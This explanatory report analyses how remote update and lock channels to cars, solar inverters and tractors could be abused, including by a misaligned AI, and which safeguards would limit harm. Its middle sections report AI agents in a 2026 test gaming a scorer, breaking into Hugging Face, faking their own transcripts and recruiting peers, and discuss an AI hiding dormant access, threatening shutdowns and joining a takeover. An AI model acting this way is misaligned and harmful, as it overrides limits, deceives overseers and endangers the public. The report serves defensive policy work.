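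Neither event was an attack, and a robotaxi has no driver who could push it to the kerb. Still, San Francisco's emergency services had trouble when the number of stopped cars was a small fraction of the 50,000 needed for a total freeze in the Manhattan model.

### Cars that do not start the next morning

If an attacker bricks parked cars, the roads stay open, and the harm depends mostly on how long the repairs take:

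days to repair = cars bricked ÷ (technicians × cars each repairs in a day)

Suppose a maker has 1,000,000 bricked cars, half as many as Tesla recalled in December 2023, and 2,000 workshops, each with five technicians who can drop all other work. The workshop numbers do not come from any maker.

| Repair needed | Cars repaired a day | Days for all the cars |
|---|---|---|
| A remote fix reaches 90 percent; technicians reload the rest in workshops, eight a day each | 80,000, after the remote fix | 1 to 2 |
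| Technicians reload every car in a workshop, eight a day each | 80,000 | 13 |
| Technicians travel to every car, four a day each | 40,000 | 25 |
| Every car needs a new control unit, and suppliers deliver 5,000 a day | 5,000 | 200 |

Repairs would probably take longer than 13 days, because cars that won't start need a tow to the workshop, and 80,000 tows a day would be hard to arrange. A maker with a fifth as many technicians would need about 63 days. If damaged parts need replacing, extra technicians would hardly help, because repairs could go no faster than the parts arrive. In each case the average owner would wait about half the total time. The maker could repair ambulances and doctors' cars first.

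Most drivers would still have a working car, since one maker rarely sells most of the cars in a country. The others could share a car or take the bus. A city that buys most of its buses from one maker would have fewer alternatives if those buses stopped. But buses spend the night in depots, where mechanics can repair them one after another. Ten technicians each repairing four buses a day would finish Copenhagen's 262 Yutong buses in about a week, provided they had clean software.

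### A week of late planting in Iowa

Farm machines do their most urgent work in a few weeks of the year. A tractor that stops in January may be repaired before anyone needs it, but the same fault during planting in May reduces the harvest.

In Iowa, the best time to plant corn is from about mid-April to 15 or 20 May (Licht and Anderson, *Planting delayed for most of Iowa*). Corn planted before mid-May can reach more than 95 percent of its potential yield. After that, each day of delay reduces yield more, because the growing season is shorter and the plants are more likely to flower in hot, dry weather. Nielsen (2024), in *The Planting Date Conundrum for Corn*, estimates the loss at about 0.3 percent a day in early May and about 1 percent a day from 15 May. A seed-company agronomist quoted in AgWeb's *Rain Delay?* estimates a slightly smaller loss, with a drop from 95 to 92 percent between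 15 and 20 May.

The expected yield in Iowa was 201.4 bushels an acre in 2022, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Expectations from Delayed Planting* (2022). At Nielsen's rates, each day's delay reduces that yield by about 0.6 bushels an acre in early May and 2 bushels an acre after 15 May. If a farmer has 1,000 acres left to plant on 15 May and a locked tractor delays the work by seven days, the farmer loses about 14,000 bushels, or $56,000 at $4 a bushel.

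The loss to the whole state would be proportionally much smaller. Iowa farmers planned to plant 13.1 million acres of corn in 2026. If 30 percent of that was still unplanted on 15 May, and 30 percent of the remaining work depended on the locked machines, a week's delay would affect about 1.2 million acres. The loss would be roughly 17 million bushels, or 0.6 percent of the state's crop.

In the extreme case, which gives an upper limit, nobody in Iowa could plant corn until 15 May. If farmers then planted a million acres a day, which is about their fastest pace, they would finish around 28 May. With yields at 95 percent of potential for corn planted on 15 May and falling by 1 percent for each day after that, the state would lose about 11 or 12 percent of its potential crop. An attacker would have to stop every brand of tractor for a month to cause this.

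Weather often affects yields more than the planting date does. Nielsen found that planting dates explained only about 13 percent of the year-to-year variation in Indiana's corn yields. In 2009, farmers there had planted only 20 percent of the corn by 15 May, yet yields were 9.5 percent above trend. Yields would probably have been higher still with earlier planting, so a good summer can hide the yield lost to a delay.

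National statistics suggest a larger loss than these field figures. The economist Scott Irwin, quoted in AgWeb's *How Important Are This Year's Planting Delays?*, estimates that the average US yield falls by 0.35 bushels an acre for each 1 percent of the crop planted after 20 May. That is 35 bushels for every late acre, more than two weeks' loss at Nielsen's higher rate. Some late fields are delayed that long. Wet springs may also damage the crop in other ways. If so, Irwin's figure would overstate the harm from a software fault in dry weather.

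The cost of a delayed harvest is harder to estimate. Ripe corn can stand in the field for some weeks, but it gradually loses some grain to wind and rot.

### The solar storm of May 2024

A natural test came on the weekend of 10 May 2024, when a solar storm disrupted the satellite signals that tractors use to steer, in the middle of corn planting. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* describes guidance as the main problem for farming. In 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*, Nebraska farmer Kevin Kenney said that "all the tractors" were sitting at the ends of the field. A group of Deere dealerships warned that farmers who had planted with inaccurate guidance would have trouble at harvest.

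Estimates of the damage vary widely. Klaudt (2025), in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, gives an "assumed" loss of $565 million for Midwestern crop producers. The article draws on Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University. A poster by Griffin models a four-hour stop in three scenarios, with losses of $282 million, $988 million and $1,695 million. But a lender's representative quoted in AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* knew of scattered delays but no major disruption.

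The modelled losses look too high for a four-hour delay. Four hours is a third of a twelve-hour working day, so at a yield loss of 1 percent per day of delay, it would reduce the yield by about 0.33 percent. Even if none of Iowa's corn had been planted yet and every tractor there had stopped, the loss would have been about 9 million bushels, or $35 million. Iowa grows roughly a sixth of American corn, so the national loss on the same extreme assumptions would be about $210 million, which is below the poster's lowest estimate. Losses could be larger if rain then kept farmers out of the fields for days, but that would depend on local weather.

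The storm affected many brands at once, which an attack on one maker would not. It was also much milder than a remote lock, because the engines still ran, farmers with older habits or equipment could steer by hand, and the signals came back without anyone repairing a tractor. The storm is therefore good evidence that farming can absorb a stop of several hours at a bad time, but little evidence about a stop of several weeks.

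### Machines that would still run

The mix of brands and ages would limit the damage on farms, as it would on roads. Many older tractors have no modem, and others were never connected. A farmer with a locked tractor may be able to use an old one, borrow one from a neighbour or hire a contractor.

Farmers whose machines are locked could borrow some spare capacity from their neighbours. At their fastest pace, Iowa's farmers could plant all their corn and soybeans in just over 14 days. If a lock disabled 30 percent of the machines and the rest kept up that pace, planting would take about 21 days, still within the planting window of about five weeks. But farmers can't plant in wet soil, and a rainy spring might not offer 21 suitable days. Neighbours would also need their own machines during the same dry spells, and in a district with one dominant dealer, many of those machines could be from the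 same maker and locked too.

The harm to the season would then depend on how quickly the machines could be repaired. If a dealer has 1,000 locked tractors and five technicians who each visit four a day, the last farmer waits 50 days and misses the planting window. The wait would be shorter if farmers could reload the software themselves.

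## What could a misaligned AI system do with these channels?

No misaligned AI system is known to have used a manufacturer's remote connection to stop, damage or steer vehicles, inverters or farm machines. The closest event was in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, which did not control any machinery. Claims about what such a system could do with a fleet are therefore inferences, based partly on what AI agents have done to ordinary computer networks and partly on what people have done to these machines.

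An AI system could gain control of a channel by breaking in from outside or by persuading one of the maker's employees to help. It might also already have access because the maker uses it to write, test or release software.

### Breaking in

From outside, an AI system would have to get into the maker's network and then reach the servers that send commands or build updates.

Models became much better at breaking into company networks during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack, built by Britain's AI Security Institute, on a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder exercise, with stronger security and no route in planted by the designers. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI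 model, never did.

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest of the model's twelve successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The test was easier than a real attack because Thesis9 had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Attacking a real manufacturer might cost a hundred times as much, or about $5,000. At that price, one attempt on each of the eleven inverter makers that could switch off 3 GW in Europe would cost about $55,000, so cost is unlikely to deter an attacker.

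There is less evidence on industrial equipment. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's AI agent, running automatically, solved 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 contest built around simulated industrial control systems, and briefly led the field. The company is describing its own product, and contest puzzles are designed to have solutions. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers. The energy, water and farming industries use controllers of this type to run pumps and monitor processes. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were still scouting and developing their tools, relying on known flaws and looking for controllers that owners had left open to the internet. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an AI system tries to take over a carmaker's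 or inverter maker's update server.

The main safeguard against an intruder is to separate the office network, where many break-ins start, from the servers that build, sign and send updates. An intruder in the office network can't sign firmware if the signing key is kept offline, but may still reach the server that sends commands. AI systems have also found weaknesses in cryptography itself, but using a stolen password is much simpler.

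### Attacks by people using AI

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine cheap open models with "agentic" frameworks, programs that let a model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. These systems work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC also said that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses, that they are noisy and so easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that future tools might be built for stealth.

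The FBI followed on 5 December with a notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. "Super intelligence" is just the term that an executive order tells US agencies to use for AI, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

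Both warnings are evidence of what people can do with AI tools, not of what an AI system would do unprompted. They matter for fleets because the weaknesses are familiar. An installer's account with a reused password, or a controller that still has its factory setting, may have been safe for years only because nobody had time to look for it. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* includes a warning that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years.

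### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Evidence about how AI systems behave comes mostly from accidents in testing. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

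The largest of these incidents is also the best documented. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices studying what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

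OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from one internal package server, which did not isolate its users. Agents noticed each other's traces there and turned the server into a message board, which about 1,200 of them eventually used.

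Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. They didn't submit them, because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent much of the next three days looking for a way to fool this imaginary check. This led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack, over 90 percent joined quickly, although their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

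One part of the incident comes close to an attack on an update channel. Some agents built altered versions of the programs they were supposed to break into, and tried to make the package server deliver these instead of the genuine ones. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed, but towards the end of the period they studied, agents obtained administrator rights over the server, which the researchers think would have made the swap easy. A package server does a similar job to a carmaker's update server, since other computers install what it sends.

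The agents also learned to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes the researchers found were all small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible, but the researchers could have missed more careful ones.

These agents were misaligned, but only in pursuit of a passing score, and they showed no interest in power or in harming anyone. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. If so, an agent given a poorly specified task might end up in an inverter maker's network without anyone planning an attack.

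### An agent inside the maker

An AI agent that helps write or release a manufacturer's software doesn't need to break into the update system. Few makers of vehicles or inverters say publicly how much of this work they let AI agents do, so it's hard to judge how common this kind of access is today.

A misaligned AI agent working on a manufacturer's update software could put a harmful change into the source code, weaken a test that would have caught it, or alter the release settings so that an update skips the early stages of its rollout. Signature checks would not catch this. The safeguard is to divide the work so that the agent that writes a change cannot approve, sign or release it, and a person reads the change before release.

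AI agents can write more changes than the maker's engineers can review. Suppose agents write 500 changes a week and the engineers can properly read 50. If the engineers choose at random, they have a 10 percent chance of reading the one harmful change, and they may still miss what it does. They would do better to read every change to code that can stop the machine, but they would need to know which code that is. Jeep's faulty 2025 update was for the telematics unit, which few people would have expected to be able to stop the vehicle.

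A maker might use a second AI system as the reviewer. This works well against ordinary mistakes, but two copies of the same model may share the same faults. In July, agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help what they called their "peers". A reviewer from another developer would be safer. Test results should also come from a system that the agent under review cannot write to, because the OpenAI agents quickly learned to fake theirs.

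An outsider could also misuse a well-behaved agent. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer tickets, and that an internal AI tool may follow them when it reads the material. At an inverter maker, the ticket might be a fault report about a rooftop solar system. The FBI advises having a person check any settings change before a system that reads such material can make it.

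### Persuading the people who hold the keys

The third route is to deceive staff. Keeping the signing key in a tamper-resistant box prevents an employee from giving it away, but the employee can still use it to sign the wrong file. People have already used borrowed or forged identities to get into these channels, as in the Texas and Li Auto cases, and AI makes such deception more convincing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

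People planned all of those crimes. The agents in July did pressure others to help, but only other agents. Some acted as "recruiters" and talked agents that had little to lose into experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. It is unknown how well an AI system acting alone could pressure or persuade a carmaker's engineers to help.

The usual safeguard is to require two people to approve anything important, and its value depends heavily on how many people can give approval. The table is based on the assumption that an attacker approaches all of them and that each independently has a 2 percent chance of being fooled.

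| Staff who can approve | Chance of success if one approval is enough | Chance of success if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 | 10 percent | 0.4 percent |

With fifty approvers, a two-person rule still fails about a quarter of the time. Cutting the list to five does more good than adding the second approval, and doing both nearly blocks this kind of attack. Each attempt also risks exposure. If one in five of the people who aren't fooled reports the approach, someone will almost certainly report it before the fiftieth call. An AI system trying to avoid detection would have to choose one or two people and spend a long time on them.

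### Why these channels might matter in a takeover

Most arguments about AI takeover deal with power in general and seldom with particular machines. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-developed version in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). In the scenario he thinks most likely, companies hand more and more work to AI systems, until these run warehouses, factories and data centres, operate robots and write most code. Few people still understand the details, so companies train the systems based on results, and other AI systems do most of the checking. If all of these systems then tried to remove humans from power, he thinks they would probably succeed.

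Christiano mentions cars only in passing. When a listener objected that some failures of ordinary equipment, such as the power grid, would already be catastrophic, he agreed that one can imagine such cases. He offered the failure of all cars as a not especially striking example that might be "enough to kill everyone". He gave no argument for this, and the traffic and farm studies don't suggest that disabling a single maker's fleet would cause anything close to that much harm. He never mentions over-the-air updates or remote locks, so any link between his argument and these channels is an inference.

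The inference is reasonable because a single channel can reach many machines. An AI system that wanted to affect a million machines one at a time would need a million successes, each with some chance of failure, but it would need only one if it went through the maker. The agents in July also showed that many copies of a model can divide up a large job, so a system with enough copies could work on several makers at once.

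A misaligned AI system might also use these channels to create a shock that prompts other AI systems to turn against people at the same time. Christiano compares such a simultaneous turn to a coup. Behaving well is each system's best policy while it expects people or other systems to stop it. Once control seems to be slipping, joining in becomes attractive, and each system that joins weakens control further. He gives war as an example of a shock that could start this. Although Christiano doesn't draw this conclusion himself, a blackout or a city full of stopped cars might also start it, since either would keep the authorities busy and make strange behaviour elsewhere harder to notice.

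An AI system could also benefit from controlling a fleet without disabling it. For example, it might threaten to stop a country's buses unless its developer left it running. To be believed, it would probably have to give a demonstration, such as switching off one town's inverters for a minute, and the maker would then know which channel to close. The threat would still work only if the maker couldn't close the channel in time, or if harmful code was already on the machines, since closing the channel would not remove it.

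An attacker could direct some machines as well as stop them. Unlike an ordinary car, a robotaxi can drive with nobody at the wheel, so it could be sent to block a chosen junction, carry goods, or hit someone. The same applies to driverless tractors and warehouse robots. For now, these fleets are far smaller than the millions of ordinary cars that one maker can reach. Directing the machines is also harder than sending a stop command, because the attacker would have to send new destinations through the operator's system or replace the driving software.

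### Objections, and a system that waits

These arguments are easiest to challenge if we assume that an AI system would shut down a fleet the same day it took control. A more careful system might gain access and then do nothing for months or years.

Christiano gives a reason to expect this. When an AI system misbehaves in a small way, its developers notice and train it not to do that. The system may learn to behave, or it may learn to avoid only the bad behaviour that people would catch, and he thinks it is unclear which of these training would teach. A system that had learned the second would have no reason to try small attacks that people would catch, so the first attack on a fleet might come without smaller ones before it. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one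 we get".

Human attackers already gain access to infrastructure for possible later use. SimSpace's *Critical infrastructure AI cyber attacks* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group. US agencies, which attribute the group to China, said in 2024 that it had been inside some American networks for at least five years.

An AI system that wants to keep running has a strong reason not to cause a general collapse, because it needs electricity, chips and repairs. A blackout across Europe would shut down its own data centres once their backup generators ran out of fuel, and a standstill on the roads would hold up spare parts. It has less reason to avoid stopping the cars in one city or the inverters of a country where it has no computers. Nor would this dependence deter a system with very short-term aims, such as the systems Christiano describes that would be content to control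 their own reward for half a minute. Preparing access without using it also wouldn't interrupt the system's power supply. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems eventually run the factories and data centres themselves, so a system that could wait that long would depend less on people by the time it acted.

A mass shutdown would also alert defenders, though it would not necessarily reveal who was responsible. Thousands of engineers would look for the cause, and the maker would change its keys and passwords. Staff at the Polish heating plant did not even recognise the shutdown as an attack at first. A system that only prepared access would avoid this response but still leave traces. Defenders have a real chance of finding these while AI-driven attacks are as noisy as the NCSC describes, but they can also miss them for a while. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards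 in training from May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Most stops can be undone, and Jeep and Rivian both repaired their cars remotely within days. But an attacker who prepares in advance weakens this reassurance more than any of the others. The attacker can wait for planting season or a sunny Sunday in June, and have firmware ready that blocks repairs. The clean software for a repair also comes from the company the intruder has broken into, so the maker would first have to work out which of its files it could trust. Offline copies from before the break-in would help, but only if someone knew when it began. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI in general, warning that containment may fail if a system gains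 significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

The strongest objection is that being able to stop a machine doesn't let an AI system use it. Disabling a million tractors would make people poorer, but the system couldn't use those tractors to plough, build or guard anything. To gain from the shutdown, it would need either another source of power that grows while people are distracted or people who give in to its threats. Waiting would help the system only to the extent that driverless vehicles and robots become common. If they do, the same channels will reach machines that can carry out orders, and the objection will be much weaker.

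But an AI system that waits may lose its access, because makers replace servers, change passwords and fix flaws for reasons unrelated to the intruder. If a hidden system has a 5 percent chance of losing its access each month, it has a 29 percent chance of still having it after two years and a less than 5 percent chance after five. A system with access to ten such makers could expect to keep access to about three after two years, and discovery at one might alert the rest. At a maker where the monthly chance is only 1 percent, the system would more likely than not still have access after five years. How long an AI system could wait therefore depends largely on ordinary security work.

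Developers also often replace an AI model within months, so a plan that takes years would need successors with the same aims, or a copy of the model running somewhere its developer couldn't switch off. Among the agents in July, the one that started the main message board gave its notes to a later agent, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. But that handover took hours, and the agents shared a goal because OpenAI had given them all the same test.

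## Which technical safeguards would limit the harm?

Most machines today check only who sent a command. If it comes with the maker's credentials, they carry it out, regardless of how many other machines have received the same command. Safeguards can make those credentials harder to use. They can also limit how many machines carry out a command at once, what it can change and how long the machines stay broken.

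### Closing routes to the machine

Having no remote link is the surest way to limit who can send commands. Pelican, which sells Yutong buses in Britain, says it updates them only by hand and with the customer's written permission, according to Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off*. This is practical for buses, which return to a depot every night, but not for solar inverters, because technicians would have to visit a million roofs for every update.

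If a product keeps its remote connection, storing signing keys offline and requiring a second check at login make it harder to steal access. Buyers also need to know all the ways a product can be accessed remotely. *Inverter & Supply Chain Cybersecurity*, from the American solar trade association SEIA, recommends that buyers get lists of a product's hardware and software parts and the right to inspect it.

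Ruter kept the link to its Yutong buses but placed itself between the buses and incoming signals. Everything sent to the critical functions takes one route, so Ruter can hold back signals and examine updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls to keep control local. But it may not learn much from the updates, because makers encrypt them and give outsiders no open access to them, as Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) point out in *ITS Norway mener*. Without the maker's help, Ruter might see only that an update had arrived, its size and how many buses it was for. Even that could be a useful warning, for example if an unannounced update for every bus arrived during a political crisis.

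Removing the SIM card, as some people in the Norwegian debate have proposed, would leave any Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite connection open, and a maker can build an electronic SIM into a chip where nobody would notice it. Breivik and Tjomsland write that Ruter's test never demonstrated removing the card, and that the testers only suggested isolating the communication module that holds it. Tests planned for autumn 2026 were to include removing the card. Isolation will get harder with time. Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and expects the next generation to be more integrated.

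### A Trusted Entity between maker and device

Ruter manages hundreds of buses, so it can act as its own gatekeeper, but a household with one inverter can't. In October 2025, *Policy Proposal to Mitigate Cybersecurity Risks in Distributed Energy Resources*, by Davidson, Osenberg and Sadot, proposed that independent companies do the job. Davidson is the DNV engineer who presented the study for SolarPower Europe.

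One proposal would route every update and every command that matters to the grid through a "Trusted Entity". The owner would choose one when connecting a solar or battery system and could switch later without a fee. The previous entity would have 30 days to hand over the keys. Any private company could apply, as long as it was based in the EU and not controlled from outside it. A European inverter maker could own a Trusted Entity if it kept the two businesses separate, but that separation is a weak barrier if an intruder is already inside the maker's network.

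The Trusted Entity would watch for aggregate commands and block them, spread them out or limit how many pass at once. Suppose a maker's server orders 1.25 million home inverters of 8 kW each, or 10 GW in all, to stop at noon, and the rule allows 0.5 GW every five minutes. The Trusted Entity would pass on 62,500 orders at noon and 62,500 more at 12:05. The last inverters would stop at 1:35 p.m., which would leave time for somebody to phone the maker. Davidson and colleagues leave the actual limits to the European Commission.

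Updates would go out in stages, and devices could return to the old version. The Trusted Entity would enforce the stages, so an intruder on the manufacturer's server couldn't skip them. Inverters would install updates only while producing less than about 30 percent of their peak output. If an update failed at dawn, the grid would lose little power immediately, and its operators would have some hours to prepare for a shortage at noon.

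The plan by Davidson and colleagues is weaker against hidden code. Their overview says the plan will ensure that updates contain no backdoors. The detailed rules require signatures, records of important changes and official approval for changes to the most critical functions, but they don't require anyone to read or test the code. A harmful update with a harmless description could pass.

The plan could also miss small systems. Davidson and colleagues haven't fixed the size above which owners must register, but give 4.2 kW as an example. A million 4 kW systems would fall below that and could together supply 4 GW. But companies with remote access to large amounts of power would have separate duties regardless of system size, and any that couldn't meet them would have to give up that access or go through a company that could.

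### A core that ordinary updates cannot change

A gatekeeper can do little once harmful software is on the device. Davidson and colleagues therefore want each inverter to have a separate, protected core, which they call a Trusted Execution Environment. It would control power output, measure voltage and frequency, handle cryptography and respond to emergencies. It would have to keep the basic functions running whatever happened to the other software, and ordinary updates couldn't alter it.

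The core should take the measurements because an inverter has to disconnect quickly when the grid fails. If the outer software supplied the readings, it could report a false fault and cause the core to switch off a working inverter.

The core could also check the state of the grid before carrying out an order. Davidson and colleagues propose that an inverter postpone a shutdown if it senses that voltage or frequency is already abnormal, for example when the voltage is too high. This might have helped in Spain and Portugal in 2025, where each disconnection pushed the voltage up further. But on a sunny day with low demand, the grid operator may need to turn solar systems off, and the rule would delay a genuine emergency order. The operator would need an exception, which an intruder with the operator's credentials could also use.

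Random delays are a simpler protection. The core could wait for a random time of up to 30 minutes before carrying out any remote order to stop. If Huawei's fleet received an order to drop 26 GW at noon, the grid would lose about 0.9 GW a minute instead of all 26 GW at once. The containment reserves alone could cover the loss for about three and a half minutes, and by then other reserves would be starting. The delay helps only if someone notices the order and cancels it, because otherwise all 26 GW would still be gone by 12:30.

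Each inverter would have to pick its own delay before obeying a shutdown order, and the sender must not be able to predict it. Otherwise the sender could time the orders so that all the inverters stopped together. The off switch on the wall should work immediately, to protect firefighters and electricians.

Cars could have similar rules, such as never cutting drive power while the car is moving. Davidson and colleagues present the car industry as proof that protected cores work, and name Tesla, Volkswagen, Ford and BMW among the companies that use them. But they overstate the case when they write that such designs "ensure" that driving functions stay protected. In the 2025 Jeep failure, a fault in the telematics unit's software cut the power of moving cars. Jeep isn't on their list, but its failure shows that one computer in a car can disrupt another even when they do separate jobs.

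### Repair without the maker's server

A fleet can recover faster if its machines can restart from a clean copy of their software. Davidson and colleagues would require a protected boot partition that checks the firmware at every start and returns to an earlier version if the check fails. They also want Trusted Entities to practise such rollbacks every year. If 1.25 million inverters were bricked and rollback revived 90 percent of them, 10,000 technicians each fixing five a day could repair the rest in two and a half days. Without rollback, repairing all of them would take 25 days. An older version contains every flaw found since its release, so a revived inverter should update itself before it accepts other commands.

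The plan could make recovery harder, because an inverter that loses contact with its Trusted Entity may enter a "safe mode" and stay off the grid until an authorised operator clears it. Read literally, this would let an attacker take inverters off the grid by flooding the Trusted Entity's servers with traffic, much as Delta's customers in Russia lost the use of their cars when its servers went down. After a wide blackout, mobile networks may also be down, so inverters that could have helped could be kept off the grid. Davidson and colleagues do require communications that survive a blackout, but it would be safer if a device that had passed its own firmware check could run on its last good settings.

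Local control that doesn't rely on the cloud would let an owner start the machine, change basic settings and switch off remote access, even if the maker's server was down or sending harmful commands. The owner could use a cable, a physical key or a direct Wi-Fi connection. The local connection needs its own login, which basic Modbus lacks. Local control doesn't help if the firmware itself is harmful, unless the owner also has a clean copy to install.

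Owners would first have to know that the firmware had changed. Charalambos Konstantinou's group at KAUST uses counters in an inverter's chip to record how legitimate firmware behaves, and then looks for deviations. He told pv magazine that the method was 97 percent accurate on a commercial microinverter and that later work reached 100 percent with a single counter. Both figures are laboratory results. If 3 percent of a million healthy inverters set off false alarms, technicians would have 30,000 to check. Many inverter chips may also lack suitable counters, so the group has proposed building them from the firmware. Even a perfect detector would be of little use today, because the communication standards have no way to pass its result to the owner or grid operator.

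### South Australia's relevant agents

Davidson and colleagues cite South Australia as a place where a layer between maker and inverter already works. Since 28 September 2020, owners of new solar systems there have had to appoint a "relevant agent" who can disconnect the system remotely. The state wanted a way to switch off solar power when too much threatened the grid. An agent must be able to act within 15 minutes of an order at any time in daylight, according to the Department for Energy and Mining's *How do I register as a Relevant Agent?* Each system has one agent. Before approving an agent, the regulator assesses it and has it demonstrate its technology.

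The Department for Energy and Mining's *List of Relevant Agents* (2025) suggests that makers may still be able to shut down their fleets of inverters, although Davidson and colleagues say that inverters accept such orders only from the agent. Of the list's 49 entries, 33 describe control through an API, an interface that lets one company's software give orders to another's. Many of the agents are inverter makers, including AlphaESS, FoxESS and Sofar. When the grid company acts as agent, it passes the order to its "Technology Providers", and installers have to connect each system to the provider's online portal, as SA Power Networks' *Relevant Agent FAQ's* explains. In these cases, orders often pass through the maker's cloud, which the agent route is supposed to replace.

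About a dozen entries use a separate device instead, such as a relay in the electricity meter. This lets the state switch equipment off without relying on the maker, but the maker can still switch it off too.

The scheme turns solar systems off, as the state designed it to, but it offers very little protection against a hostile maker and adds another route for an intruder. SA Power Networks runs 20 of the 49 entries, covering inverters from Huawei, Sungrow, SMA, Fronius and others. Someone who got into its systems might be able to switch off many brands at once.

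### India's national platform

India's scheme is closer to what Davidson and colleagues have in mind. It applies to inverters installed under PM Surya Ghar, a subsidy programme meant to put solar panels on 10 million homes. Energetica India's *Govt Mandates OEMs under PM Surya Ghar to Connect Inverters* reports that in July 2025 the renewable energy ministry ordered makers to connect these inverters to servers in India so that "monitoring and control of millions of inverters" would stay with government agencies.

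Under the ministry's *Draft guidelines on RMS for inverter communication devices/dongles/ data-logger with Centralised Platform* (2025), each data logger gets its own certificate, tied to the number that identifies its modem. Messages are encrypted and are valid only if they include a one-time password, which the platform renews every 15 to 60 minutes. The platform can read data, send commands and change settings, including which server the logger contacts. These measures protect well against an outsider who records or forges messages, but not against an intruder on the platform, because the platform issues the passwords.

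Davidson and colleagues conclude that makers under this scheme can't send hidden stop commands from their own cloud servers. That holds only if the inverter has no other outside connection, such as its own Wi-Fi. They also acknowledge that the draft doesn't require anyone to audit firmware before its release, so a maker could still put dormant code in an inverter.

The scheme is also unfinished. In April 2026 the ministry was still calling the platform "upcoming", according to *MNRE Issues Testing Guidelines for Inverter RMS under PM Surya Ghar Scheme* (Dey, 2026). *MNRE's M2M SIM Push* (Kumar, 2026) reported on 7 December that some makers had nearly certified their mobile data devices, while others were asking to use Wi-Fi for longer. The programme closes on 31 March 2027, so many of its inverters may have been installed before the safeguard was working.

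### Four cases

The table compares how these safeguards would perform in four situations: a thief has stolen a maker's signing key; a maker has decided, or been forced, to stop its own fleet; dormant code has been in the firmware for months; and an intruder controls an intermediary, such as a Trusted Entity or India's platform. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these combinations.

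| Safeguard | Stolen key | Hostile maker | Dormant code | Compromised intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several offline keys | Strong, if the thief has only one | None | None | Stops forged firmware, not commands |
| Trusted Entity | Slows the attack, if no other route is open | Slows commands and visibly bad updates | Little, unless someone studies the code | Fails |
| Protected core with random delays | Limits the harm, if the stolen key can't change the core | Limits the harm, if someone else approves core changes | Limits the harm, unless the code is in the core | Limits the harm, if the intermediary can't change the core |
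| Ruter's delay and firewall | Gives time to react | Gives time to react | Little, if updates are unreadable | Fails if the intruder controls Ruter's own system |
| South Australia's agents | None | Little or none | None | Adds a way to switch off many brands |
| India's platform | Helps, if no other route is open | Blocks the maker's commands, not its firmware | None | Fails for the whole programme |
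| Local control without a cloud | Helps owners who disconnect in time | Helps owners who disconnect in time | None before it activates | Helps owners who disconnect in time |
| Detection of altered firmware | Good, if owners can see the result | None if the maker defines what is normal | May notice the code once it runs | Detects changed firmware, not commands |
| Clean copies held elsewhere | Speeds up repair | Speeds up repair, if the copy predates the attack | Helps only if the copy is older than the code | Speeds up repair, if the intruder can't reach the copies |

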